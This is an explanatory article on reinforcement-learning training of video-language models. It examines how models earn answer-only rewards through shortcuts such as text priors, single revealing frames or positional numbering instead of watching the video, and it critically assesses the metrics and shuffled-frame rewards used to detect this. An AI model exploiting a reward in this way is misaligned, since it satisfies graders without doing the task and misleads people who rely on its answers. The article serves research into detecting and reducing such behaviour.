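# Penalising shortcut reasoning in reinforcement learning for multimodal and video models

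## How video models learn by reinforcement, and how shortcuts are detected

A video-language model is a neural network that takes a video and a written question and produces a written answer. Since 2025 many developers have trained such models by reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, a program compares each answer with an answer key, and training raises the probability of the answers that matched. The method is inexpensive because nobody has to judge the reasoning. But this also means a model can earn the reward without following what happens in the video, either by picking the option that sounds most likely or by recognising a single frame that gives away the answer.

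Researchers have tried to close the gap with additional rewards. Many of these depend on whether the model's answer changes when the video is altered, for example by shuffling its frames or playing it backwards. A model trained on such a reward might learn to use video in general, or it might learn only to pass that particular test. The measurements used to distinguish these outcomes are easy to misread.

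### From a video to an answer

*Video-LMM Post-Training* (Tang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the standard design of video models. A vision encoder converts the frames into vectors. A connector, typically a linear layer or a small network, maps those vectors into the space that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the frames and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

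The model receives only a sample of the video's frames. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, gave their models at most eight evenly spaced frames per clip. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, used 32, and Liang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR*, used 64 in their evaluations. Eight frames from a 40-second clip are about five seconds apart. If something begins and ends between two frames, the model can only guess when asked about it, and a correct guess earns the same reward as any other correct answer.

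Video models get information about frame order from several sources. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) distinguishes the sequence of images, the timestamps that some systems write as text before each frame, and the positional encoding, a set of indices that mark where each frame sits in the sequence. These normally agree, but they can conflict when a researcher rearranges frames, and the test result can then depend on which of them the researcher changed.

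### How a right answer changes the model

A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes by a fixed rule. For a multiple-choice question, the score is usually 1 if the chosen option matches the key and 0 otherwise. *Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025), an early and much-copied attempt to train video models with such rewards, used that rule for multiple choice and an exact match for numerical questions. It scored transcribed text by word error rate and free-form answers by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer. Recipes commonly add a small reward for putting the answer inside a required tag, so that the program can find it.

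The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which came to video from text-only reasoning models. For each question the current model writes a group of *G* complete responses, known as rollouts. The program scores them, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

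A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more probable in future, and a negative one makes them less probable.

If four of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. If only two are correct, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A correct rollout is therefore reinforced more strongly when correct rollouts are rare, however it reached the answer. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that update beyond any separate penalty on drift.

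Some versions of GRPO do not divide by the standard deviation, including the one in Tang and colleagues' introduction to the method. The group with four correct rollouts would then have advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. With a right-or-wrong reward, this changes little except the step size, but it matters more once a developer adds other terms to the reward.

Liang and colleagues give the objective that the advantages enter. Token *t* of rollout *i* contributes

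$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\{\,w_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar{w}_{i,t}A_i\,\}$$

and training maximises the average of these contributions, taken first over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts in the group. Here $w_{i,t}$ is the probability of the token under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout, and $\bar{w}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The clipping removes any benefit from pushing that ratio further than ε away from 1, which keeps each update small. Feng and colleagues also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference model.

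The advantage $A_i$ has no index *t*, so every token in a rollout carries the same advantage. Liang and colleagues point out that a decisive step of reasoning therefore gets no more credit than the filler around it. If a rollout about a video describes an event that never took place and then chooses the right option, training reinforces the invented description together with the answer.

### What counts as a shortcut

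A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer without using the visual evidence the question asks about. Suppose a clip shows a woman opening a fridge, taking out eggs and frying them. The question is what she does after opening the fridge, and the options are that she fries eggs, washes the dishes, sets the table or leaves the room. A model that follows the clip from the fridge onwards will answer that she fries eggs. A model that finds eggs in a pan in one late frame and picks the only matching option will give the same answer. The second model would still give that answer if she had fried the eggs before opening the fridge.

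An answer-only reward cannot separate the two, because it depends only on the chosen option, which is the same in both cases. In the group of eight above, two of the correct rollouts might follow the order of events and two might rely on the frying pan, and all four would have an advantage of +1. More generally, Du and colleagues state that a shortcut policy can earn the same reward as one that tracks the video when a salient frame or a language prior is enough to solve a training question. Feng and colleagues gave this as their reason for introducing T-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that compares answers on ordered and shuffled frames.

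This argument shows that a model earns the same reward whether it watches the video or guesses well, but not that training drives it towards guessing. Training would do that only if the shortcut were easier to find, or right more often over the whole training set, and only measurements during training can show whether either is true.

Researchers suspected that video questions invite shortcuts before this kind of training existed. Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, built what they called an atemporal probe. A frozen image-and-text model encoded a small set of frames from each clip, and a small trainable network selected one of the encodings, with no information about their order. The answer was based on that frame alone. The probe outperformed recent video-language models on standard benchmarks. Even in NExT-QA, which was designed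 to test causal and temporal understanding, a non-trivial subset of the questions could be answered from a single well-chosen frame. Lei, Berg and Bansal (2023) studied the same bias in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*. Results like these show that the questions allow shortcuts, but to find out whether a particular model uses them, researchers change its input.

### Taking frames away

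The most drastic change to the input is to remove the video. Blind accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly from the question and options alone. It should be near chance if the answers depend on the footage, but it is often higher. On the "action" questions of TempCompass, a benchmark of short clips, Rahman found blind accuracy of about 0.5, where chance was 0.29.

The chance baseline also needs checking, because correct answers may not be spread evenly across the options. In one set of 105 four-option questions that Sadhu and Cooper used, uniform guessing would score 25%, but always choosing C would score 31.4%. They also caution that blind accuracy can rise after training because a model relies more on wording, or for more mundane reasons such as better answer formatting.

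Blind accuracy shows how well a model can answer from the text alone, but not how it answers when it has the frames. A model that answers half the questions blind may still use the video when it is available. One that scores at chance without frames may, when given them, rely entirely on a single object, such as a frying pan. Researchers also blind models in different ways. Sadhu and Cooper omit the frames, while Rahman replaces them with blank images and keeps the timestamps.

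Liang and colleagues devised a test that comes closer to detecting when a model uses a text-based shortcut. They replaced the key segments of each video with generated clips that were related in subject but did not show the evidence. They kept the question and the original options but added "None of the above", which became the correct choice. A model that still picks the original answer is choosing one that the footage does not support. This result is still ambiguous, because a model may tend not to choose "None of the above" for reasons unrelated to the video.

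Giving the model one frame instead of none exposes shortcuts like the frying-pan one, but the result depends on which frame is used. A random frame may be blurred or uninformative, so Buch and colleagues trained a network to choose one. Rahman notes that the first frame gives away the answer to questions about which of two events came first. He measures the multi-frame gain, which is accuracy on the full video minus accuracy on a single frame. On TempCompass this was about 21 or 22 points for both main model families he studied, Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, so those models do use several frames, though the gain doesn't show whether they use the order of the frames.

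### Putting frames in the wrong order

Shuffling keeps every frame and destroys the sequence. Order advantage is accuracy with the frames in true order minus accuracy with the same frames shuffled. Sadhu and Cooper define it over *n* questions as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ord}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(c_i^{\mathrm{ord}} - c_i^{\mathrm{shuf}}\right)$$

where each *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reported beside blind accuracy, it splits a score into parts. In *InfiniteWorld* (2026), a benchmark that includes simulator-rendered videos, the model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.67 from text alone, 42.75 with shuffled frames and 45.76 with ordered ones. The frames were worth about ten points, and only three of those depended on presenting them in order.

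The other seven points are not evidence of shortcuts, because some questions require many frames but not their order. Questions about speed are the clearest example in Rahman's data. Both model families gained 11 points from seeing the full video instead of a single frame, but only 5 points (Molmo2) and 1 point (Qwen3-VL) from seeing the frames in order. He treats differences of less than about 2.5 points between whole-benchmark scores as noise from the particular shuffle.

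Shuffled frames can also still reveal chronology. Someone given shuffled pictures of a whole egg, a cracked egg and a fried egg can put them in order. Sadhu and Cooper stress that shuffling retains such physical state cues, so a model may use visual evidence to answer a question about order correctly and still show no order advantage. They add that the average can hide opposite changes. For example, the order advantage is zero if shuffling makes ten correct answers wrong and corrects ten others.

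The handling of timestamps and positions also matters. If each timestamp moves with its frame, the input still contains the true order as text. When Rahman left the images in order and scrambled only their positional indices, Molmo2 lost almost as much accuracy as it did from a full shuffle of the images (the full shuffle lowered accuracy by 18 to 29 points, and the two losses differed by at most 3.4). Qwen3-VL lost only 3 to 6 points. He also played clips backwards while keeping the original forward indices. Asked which way something moved, the 8-billion-parameter Molmo2 reported the forward direction on 67% of questions and the direction actually shown on 8%. Qwen3-VL at the same size reported the forward direction on 5% and the direction shown on 65%. An order advantage therefore shows that order made a difference, but not whether the model took the order from the images or from the numbering.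 Molmo2 is not ignoring the video, since its numbering is normally correct, but relying on the numbering is not what most readers would take "understands time" to mean.

A reversed clip of a door opening shows a door closing, so a researcher can mark answers about it, whereas a shuffled clip has no obvious correct description. But models often answer as if the reversed clip were running forwards. Rahman tested seven models on 95 reversed clips with no other intervention, and accuracy fell by 19 to 33 points compared with the originals. In six of the seven, between 59% and 75% of the errors matched the correct answer for the forward version, compared with about 37% expected from random errors. For example, the models answered that a building was going up when the clip was a construction time-lapse played backwards, which looks like a demolition. A model that fails on reversed clips may still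 follow ordinary motion well, so these failures can understate its ability.

### When an unchanged answer is innocent

The unchanged-answer rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer to the original and the altered video. Unlike accuracy, it requires no answer key, so it is convenient to track during training. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, calls it the visual-hacking score and computes it on five-option questions with randomly shuffled frames. According to Xu, a rate near 1 means that the answers hardly depend on the temporal content, and a model that answers the shuffled version at random would score about 0.2.

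That reading holds only if every question depends on order. Du and colleagues distinguish dynamic questions, whose correct answer changes when the video's motion or order changes, from static questions, whose answer should stay the same. The classification depends on both the question and the alteration. Flipping a video left to right changes the answer to "which way does the car go?" but not to "what colour is the car?"

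An ideal viewer that takes no shortcuts can still give many of the same answers after the videos are shuffled. Suppose a test has 100 five-option questions, 60 static and 40 dependent on order, and the viewer answers them all correctly on the original videos. After shuffling, it keeps its 60 static answers but must guess on the other 40 because the evidence is gone. About one guess in five, or 8 in total, repeats the original answer, so the unchanged-answer rate is about 68%. In general, with a static share *s* and *k* options, the ideal rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*.

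The count is higher when visible states reveal the order of events. If the viewer can work out the true order in half of the 40 questions from cues like the egg, and guesses on the rest, the count becomes 60 + 20 + 4 = 84. For comparison, suppose a model ignores order completely, gets the static questions right, and always picks the most plausible option on the other 40. If that option is correct half the time, the model would get 60 + 20 = 80.

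| 100 questions, 40 dependent on order | Accuracy, ordered | Accuracy, shuffled | Order advantage | Unchanged-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal viewer, guesses when order is lost | 100% | 68% | 32 points | 68% |
| Ideal viewer, recovers order from visible states in half of the 40 | 100% | 84% | 16 points | 84% |
| Model that ignores order | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 100% |

The unchanged-answer rates of a model that watches perfectly and one that ignores order entirely can therefore differ by only 16 points, on a scale that seems to run from 20 to 100. Changes in the rate during training on a fixed set of questions are still informative, because the share of static questions stays the same. The absolute rate means little without a count of the static questions. Xu describes the rate as a proxy for whether the model watches the video, tied to one class of alteration.

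A model that is nearly evenly split between two options may well change its answer when its frames are shuffled, even if it never used their order. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026) reports tests that varied only the order of the answer options. Of the answers that were correct under one ordering, 39.2% were wrong under at least one of nine others, although total scores moved by no more than 5.8 points. Running the same frames and prompts a second time changed the consensus answer on 2.34% of questions for Qwen3-VL and 3.67% for Qwen2.5-VL, because of small numerical differences in the hardware. Shuffling tests should therefore also measure how often answers change under an alteration that should be irrelevant.

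### Matched pairs

Several of these problems are less serious if the altered video has its own correct answer. A matched pair consists of two videos with the same scene, question and options, but with a difference that changes which option is correct. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model answers correctly on both videos. It is the main measure in DyBench, a benchmark by Du and colleagues.

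Pair accuracy matters because ordinary accuracy gives credit for a fixed answer. A model that answers "opening" for every clip of a door, whether played forwards or backwards, is right on one video in each pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair accuracy is zero. Guessing independently on each video would get 25% of pairs right with two options and about 6% with four. Changing answers at random can make a model look better on the unchanged-answer rate, but it raises pair accuracy little because the new answer must also be correct.

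Pair accuracy is also an imperfect test of whether a model uses motion. One video in each reversed pair conflicts with the forward-time bias, and a failure on that video does not show whether the model ignored the motion or used it but gave more weight to the bias. A model could also get both videos right from their first frames alone. When a video of a door opening is reversed, for example, one version starts with the door closed and the other with it open. Rahman's observation about opening frames applies equally to pairs that join the same two events in opposite orders. A careful benchmark therefore has to test for this shortcut separately by running the pairs on single frames.

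Pairs of this kind also contain only dynamic questions, so testing on them does not reveal whether a model has learned to change its answer whenever a video looks odd, even when the question is about the colour of the car. Du and colleagues therefore keep static questions in their training data and reward the model for not changing its answers to them.

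## What ordinary training does to a model's use of the video

Researchers have to test a model repeatedly during training to find out whether an answer-only reward makes guessing more common. Liang and colleagues did this for video in the most detail. They trained a Qwen3-VL model with standard GRPO, saved copies of it (checkpoints) as it trained, and tested every checkpoint on two sets of questions.

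### Original videos and doctored ones

The faithful set uses the original videos. The counterfactual set is the "None of the above" test, which replaces the key segments with clips from Google DeepMind's video generator, Veo 3. In the fridge example, a generated clip of the same kitchen with nobody cooking might replace the frying. "She fries eggs" would then be the shortcut answer, because the wording still favours it but the video no longer shows it.

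They tracked the share of correct answers on the first set and the share of shortcut answers on the second. A model that depends on the key segments should give many correct answers on the first and few shortcut answers on the second, so the gap between the two shares roughly measures how much those segments matter. Under GRPO, the gap shrank gradually. If, for example, correct answers rose from 65% to 68% during training while shortcut answers rose from 30% to 45%, the gap would fall from 35 points to 23, but an ordinary benchmark would show only a three-point improvement.

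Liang and colleagues conclude that training reinforces answers that the text makes likely, but the added "None of the above" option allows another explanation. If the right answer is nearly always among the listed options in training, a model can learn never to choose "None of the above". On the counterfactual set it would then choose the most plausible listed option, which is the shortcut answer, even if it used the video as much as before. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) report a similar effect in text-only models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They found that standard reinforcement finetuning could cut refusals on unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%, and that making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the lost behaviour. A control for the video test would keep the original footage and delete the correct option. If the model also stopped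 choosing "None of the above" in this control, the shrinking distance would be weak evidence about its use of video.

The untouched footage around the generated clips is a bigger problem than the clips themselves. If the video still ends with a plate of fried eggs, "she fries eggs" is a reasonable inference from what is on screen. A model that got better at such inferences would give more answers that count as shortcuts. The generated clips may be unusual input for the model, but they are the same at every checkpoint, so they cannot produce a trend unless training changes how the model handles unusual footage.

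### Confidence with and without the video

The second line of evidence concerns how sure the model is of each token. Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and highest when every token is equally likely. With the video present, the entropy at position *t* is

$$H_t^v=-\sum_{w}p(w\mid v,q,y_{<t})\,\log p(w\mid v,q,y_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, *v* is the video, *q* is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. $H_t^0$ is the same quantity with the video removed. The entropy gap is the difference,

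$$G_t=H_t^0-H_t^v$$

which is large when seeing the video makes the model much surer. Liang and colleagues averaged it over the tokens of a reference response, which they fed to every checkpoint instead of letting the model write its own. This procedure, teacher forcing, keeps the text identical across checkpoints.

They argue that if training improved the use of video, the gap should grow as uncertainty falls. On questions from the Video-MME benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B's uncertainty fell but the gap shrank, a combination they call perceptual uncertainty collapse.

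The two trends are compatible because the gap shrinks whenever uncertainty without the video falls by more than uncertainty with it. An invented example with four options shows how:

| | Uncertainty without video | Uncertainty with video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 bits (four options equally likely) | 1 bit (two equally likely) | 1 bit |
| After training | 1 bit (two equally likely) | 0.47 bits (90% on one, 10% on another) | 0.53 bits |

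After training, the model in the table is more certain, and less of its certainty comes from the video, which is how Liang and colleagues interpret their result. Measured from total ignorance (2 bits), the video provided the whole 1-bit reduction in uncertainty before training and provides 0.53 of the 1.53 bits after it. But the video still removes about half of the uncertainty that the text leaves, 50% before training and 53% after. The results are therefore also consistent with a model that has learned to get more from the text and uses the video as well as before.

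Because entropy cannot be negative, the gap can never be larger than the model's uncertainty without the video. Anything that makes the model more certain from text alone lowers that limit, and reinforcement learning often makes models more certain. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that GRPO concentrated the distribution of the first token in a language model trained on text, so this effect can occur without a model learning to ignore video.

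In an extreme case, the gap misses the video's influence completely. Suppose a model puts 99% on option A without the video and 99% on option B with it. The video has reversed the answer, but both entropies are 0.08 bits, so the gap is zero. Liang and colleagues caution that the gap reflects the video's contribution to confidence in the output, not how much visual information the model holds internally.

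The reference responses could also produce part of the pattern. Once a response has mentioned eggs and a hot pan, "fries" is easy to predict without the video. A model that gets better at continuing such text will show a smaller gap on those tokens, although it would still need the video to identify the eggs when writing its own response.

### The direction of the updates

Liang and colleagues then looked for a mechanism in the training updates. Reinforcing a token moves the model's parameters θ in the direction that makes this token more probable. They calculated whether the same move also makes the model surer in general:

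$$C_t^v=-A_t\,\nabla_\theta H_t^v\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid v,q,y_{<t})$$

The first gradient is the direction in which uncertainty grows fastest, and the second is the direction of the update. The minus sign makes the score positive when the update reduces uncertainty with the video present. A second score, $C_t^0$, uses the same update but the uncertainty without the video. They call the difference, $K_t=C_t^v-C_t^0$, visual-specific compression. If an update sharpens the model's predictions equally with and without the video, $K_t$ is zero. Under GRPO the average $K_t$ declined during training, and they infer that the updates increasingly sharpened predictions that rely on text.

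This adds less to the entropy result than it seems to. For a small step, the change in the entropy gap is approximately the step size times *K*, so *K* predicts how fast the gap will grow. If *K* shrinks but stays positive, the gap should keep growing, only more slowly. It should fall only if *K* is negative. The prediction may not match what happened in training, because *K* is calculated from reference responses, while the real updates used the model's own rollouts. Liang and colleagues defend this substitution as a controlled way to probe each checkpoint.

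*K* also tends towards zero as a model becomes confident, because there is less left to sharpen. With two options and everything else equal, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.70 to 0.95 cuts the compression score by about 87%. The score would therefore fall somewhat in almost any successful training run.

### Reweighting the tokens

The remedy that Liang and colleagues propose, Bifocal Self-distillation Policy Optimization (BSPO), leaves the reward as it is and changes how much credit each token receives. It runs every rollout through the model a second time with a weakened video, by default one in which a random 20% of the frames have swapped places. For each token it then computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

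$$d^{\,\mathrm{scp}}_{i,t}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid v,q,o_{i,<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde v,q,o_{i,<t})\big)$$

Here $\tilde v$ is the weakened video and $o_{i,<t}$ is the rollout up to that token. A large value means the token depended on what was in the video.

A second score concerns reasoning. The model compares the correct and incorrect rollouts in a group and writes a short piece of advice about the question, under instructions not to reveal the right option. The score $d^{\,\mathrm{pca}}_{i,t}$ is how far the prediction moves when this advice joins the prompt, so a small value means that the token already fits the advice. BSPO standardises both scores within each response (the bars below) and combines them into a weight:

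$$w_{i,t}=1+\lambda\tanh\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{sgn}(A_i)\,(\bar d^{\,\mathrm{scp}}_{i,t}-\bar d^{\,\mathrm{pca}}_{i,t})}{\tau}\right)$$

The new advantage is $A_i$ times this weight. With the published settings (λ = 0.5, τ = 1, and the final weight limited to between 0.8 and 1.2), the weight is always positive, so training still reinforces correct rollouts and suppresses wrong ones. Tokens in a correct rollout get up to 20% more reinforcement if they respond to the video and fit the advice, and tokens in a wrong rollout get up to 20% more suppression if they ignore the video and depart from the advice.

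BSPO standardises within each response, so it compares a rollout's tokens only with one another. Suppose one correct rollout followed the frying and another guessed from the wording. Each has some tokens that are more sensitive to the video than its others, so BSPO redistributes credit within each rollout but leaves both, including the guess, with roughly their whole advantage.

Even so, the benchmark gains are sizeable. Liang and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions from the Video-R1 dataset and compared BSPO with GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant with different clipping limits and question sampling.

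| Accuracy (%) | Video-MME | LVBench | TempCompass | MVBench | Video-MMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, GRPO | 61.6 | 40.2 | 70.5 | 61.8 | 71.4 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, DAPO | 62.7 | 40.9 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 71.2 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, BSPO | 66.7 | 44.3 | 78.0 | 68.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO | 65.4 | 40.8 | 75.8 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, DAPO | 65.9 | 41.9 | 76.3 | 67.1 | 76.2 | 72.0 |
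| Qwen3-VL-8B, BSPO | 68.2 | 44.2 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 78.1 | 73.3 |

BSPO scores 4.1 to 7.5 points higher than GRPO on the smaller model and 2.8 to 3.9 points higher on the larger one. GRPO improved the untrained 8B model by only 0.5 to 2.7 points.

The ablations, which remove one component at a time, show that better use of the video accounts for at most part of this gain. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the 8B model scores 65.5 with GRPO and 68.7 with full BSPO. Removing either the weakened-video component or the advice lowers the BSPO score to 66.7, so the two contribute equally. The kind of weakening hardly matters. When Liang and colleagues cropped or blanked the selected frames instead of shuffling them, no benchmark score changed by more than 0.8 points, so the gain does not seem to come from attention to frame order in particular.

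BSPO also reversed the trends in entropy. Uncertainty without the video stayed roughly level while uncertainty with it fell, so the gap grew. *K* stayed well above its level under GRPO, and removing the weakened-video component brought it back close to that level. But BSPO gives extra credit to tokens whose predictions depend on the video, so these measures are close to what it trains for. The distance between correct and shortcut answers also widened on the two test sets, which is better evidence because the generated clips are unlike the shuffled frames used in training.

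That result is also evidence against the idea that GRPO merely taught the model to avoid "None of the above", since BSPO used the same questions and the same reward. It does not rule the idea out, because a model that stays less certain when it has only the text may also remain more likely to pick an unusual option.

The entropy and gradient results come from one model on one benchmark, averaged over three training runs, and the accuracy table adds only one other model, a smaller one from the same family. Other video studies have consistent results using different measures. Xu reports that the unchanged-answer rate of Qwen3-VL-8B rose sharply early in training under an answer-only reward. Sadhu and Cooper found that the same model's blind accuracy rose from 17.1% to 27.6%, possibly because of better formatting or answer priors.

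### The same question with still images

The clearest decline in visual ability comes from a study of images, *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems in two runs of 400 GRPO steps. The study tested the model on matched pairs of coordinate plots that differ in one visual fact. Accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other. Pair accuracy on the plots rose slightly at first, then fell to 40.7% and 41.3%, below the untrained model's 45.5%. Neither general sharpening nor a reluctance to choose "None of the above" can explain the loss, because every plot has its own right answer.

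Models trained on the same problems with a blank grey image in place of each diagram also improved. After 100 steps, when tested with real diagrams, they had made about half the improvement of normally trained models at 3 billion parameters, and nearly four fifths at 7 billion. Much of the apparent improvement in visual reasoning therefore did not come from seeing the diagrams in training. The trained models still needed the diagrams at test time, though. Without them, the normally trained 3B model's score fell from 41% to about 10%.

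*Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports a very different result on six general benchmarks, where trained models averaged 56.3% from text alone and 55.8% with images. It attributes this to the training objective, but a test at the end of training cannot establish that, because the questions may have been just as easy to answer from text before training.

Visual ability does not always decline during training. In a shorter comparison by Ye, Jiang and colleagues, normal training of the 7B model raised pair accuracy on the plots by 3.5 points. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the KL divergence between predictions with and without the image, on tokens the model wrote itself. The divergence rose during training, and with plain DAPO it levelled off late instead of falling. The entropy gap gave a different result, perhaps partly because the two measures respond differently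 to confidence. In the earlier case where the video switches a model from A to B, raising its confidence in each answer from 70% to 99% leaves the entropy gap at zero but multiplies the KL divergence about thirteenfold. The KL measure can therefore rise because the model has become more confident in general, even if it uses the image no better.

Studies of attention, the weights that govern how much each token draws on the others, also find that models use images more after training. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that reasoning tokens in models trained by reinforcement learning attend more to image tokens in the later layers. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) follows a 3B model through training on four visual tasks, including a box-pushing puzzle and a search for objects in a 3D simulator. The model's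 accuracy on separate questions about the images improved by up to about 11 points, while its attention per image token, relative to the average token, rose only from 0.340 to 0.358. Artificially raising attention to the image in the model before this training produced part of the same improvement, so the shift in attention probably contributes.

The tasks in that study are hard to do without looking, which may explain the result. Ye, Jiang and colleagues tested this idea directly by changing the questions while keeping a plain reward for correctness and format. They generated plots and asked, for example, for the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point, which is almost impossible to guess. After 100 steps, a 7B model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots more crowded than any in its training. In 30-step runs, models trained on grey images made essentially no progress. Other models, trained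 on the real plots with captions from which they could read the answer, earned nearly full reward. When tested on the image alone, they improved by 12 points, compared with 32 for models trained without captions.

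## Rewards that compare ordered frames with shuffled or reversed ones

Questions that a model cannot guess are hard to produce in bulk, and many questions in existing video datasets can be answered from a single frame. Several developers have therefore kept the questions and changed the reward. During training, their models answer each question from both the original video and a copy with its frames shuffled or reversed. Answers from the original get a higher reward if the answers from the copy are worse or different.

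### A bonus for doing better with frames in order

Feng and colleagues introduced the best-known of these rewards, T-GRPO, with Video-R1 in March 2025. For each video question the model writes eight rollouts with the frames in order and four with the frames shuffled at random, and a program marks all twelve. If *p* is the share of correct answers among the eight and $\tilde p$ the share among the four, the temporal reward is

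$$r_t=\begin{cases}0.3 & \text{if } p\ge\tilde p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each correct rollout on ordered frames gets $r_t$ on top of its ordinary reward, and incorrect ones get no bonus. The eight ordered rollouts then go through the usual GRPO update. The four shuffled rollouts are used only to compute $\tilde p$, so the model never learns from them directly. The bonus applies only to videos, and more than half of the Video-R1 training questions are about still images.

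Suppose a model follows the cooking clip and gets six of its eight ordered rollouts right but only one of the four shuffled ones. Because its accuracy is higher on ordered frames (0.75) than on shuffled ones (0.25), each correct rollout earns 1.3 instead of 1, not counting any format reward. A model that only looks for the frying pan answers correctly about equally often in both conditions, so it isn't supposed to get the bonus.

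In practice such a model would often collect the bonus. The paper's introduction says that the ordered share must exceed the shuffled one, but its formula also accepts ties, and twelve rollouts are too few to compare two success rates reliably. If the rollouts are independent, the chance of meeting the condition on a question works out as follows:

| Model's behaviour on the question | Ties count (the formula) | Ties do not count (the prose) |
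|---|---|---|
| Ignores order, right 50% of the time | 58% | 42% |
| Ignores order, right 90% of the time | 62% | 29% |
| Always right, in either condition | 100% | 0% |
| Uses order: right 50% of the time ordered, 25% shuffled | 86% | 75% |

A model whose accuracy halves when the frames are shuffled therefore meets the published condition on 86% of such questions, and one that ignores order still meets it on 58%. Ties matter most on easy questions, where all twelve rollouts may be right. Tang and colleagues restate the rule with a margin, *m* ≥ 0, and any positive margin would exclude ties.

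An advantage of accepting ties is that correct answers to static questions keep the bonus. Du and colleagues had a language model classify 17,778 of the Video-R1 video questions from their text alone, and it labelled 16.5% as static.

Feng and colleagues report that the average temporal reward rose steadily during training, and take this as a sign of more temporally grounded reasoning. But only correct rollouts can earn the reward, and ties become more common as a model gets better at a question. The average would therefore rise with accuracy even if the model used frame order no more than before.

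### What the Video-R1 ablation measured

Video-R1 starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Feng and colleagues trained it first with supervised learning on written-out reasoning, then with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of each part, they trained further models with one part missing and tested each with 16 frames per video.

| Accuracy (%) | VSI-Bench | Video-MMMU | MMVU | MVBench | TempCompass | Video-MME |
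|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.7 | 47.8 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 72.2 | 53.1 |
| Video-R1 | 34.6 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 72.6 | 57.4 |
| GRPO instead of T-GRPO | 32.7 | 48.3 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 71.3 | 54.5 |
| No still images in training | 32.3 | 45.8 | 60.6 | 60.9 | 69.8 | 53.8 |
| No supervised stage | 31.8 | 49.5 | 63.8 | 60.4 | 70.9 | 53.8 |

The order bonus raises scores by 1.3 to 2.9 points, with an average of 1.9. Leaving out the still images lowers scores by 3.0 points on average, so the images helped more than the order bonus on these video benchmarks. All six differences favour T-GRPO, but they come from one pair of models, and chance variation between training runs could shift all six in the same direction.

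If the bonus had taught the model to use frame order, the gains should be largest where order matters most. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) measured how much accuracy the same starting model loses when its frames are shuffled. It lost 8.7 points on TempCompass and 2.8 on the short videos of Video-MME, but T-GRPO's gain was smallest on TempCompass and largest on Video-MME. Six benchmarks are too few for a firm conclusion, but this pattern does not support the idea that the improvement came from order. The ablation does not report each trained model's order advantage, which would test the idea directly.

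The whole recipe changed the TempCompass score little. The supervised stage lowered it from 72.2 to 69.2, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.6 with the order bonus and 71.3 without it.

Varying the size of the bonus had little effect. Average accuracy was similar at 0.2 and 0.3 and slightly lower at 0.1 and 0.4. Feng and colleagues conclude that the method is not sensitive to this setting. However, one would also expect little variation if, as Du and colleagues argue, GRPO's normalisation can cancel a bonus shared by every correct rollout in a group.

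Feng and colleagues also checked the written responses for temporal reasoning. They used a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to select the questions in the six benchmarks that require temporal reasoning, and then to judge whether each response contained any. By its judgments, 75.0% of Video-R1's responses did, compared with 60.2% of those from the model trained with plain GRPO.

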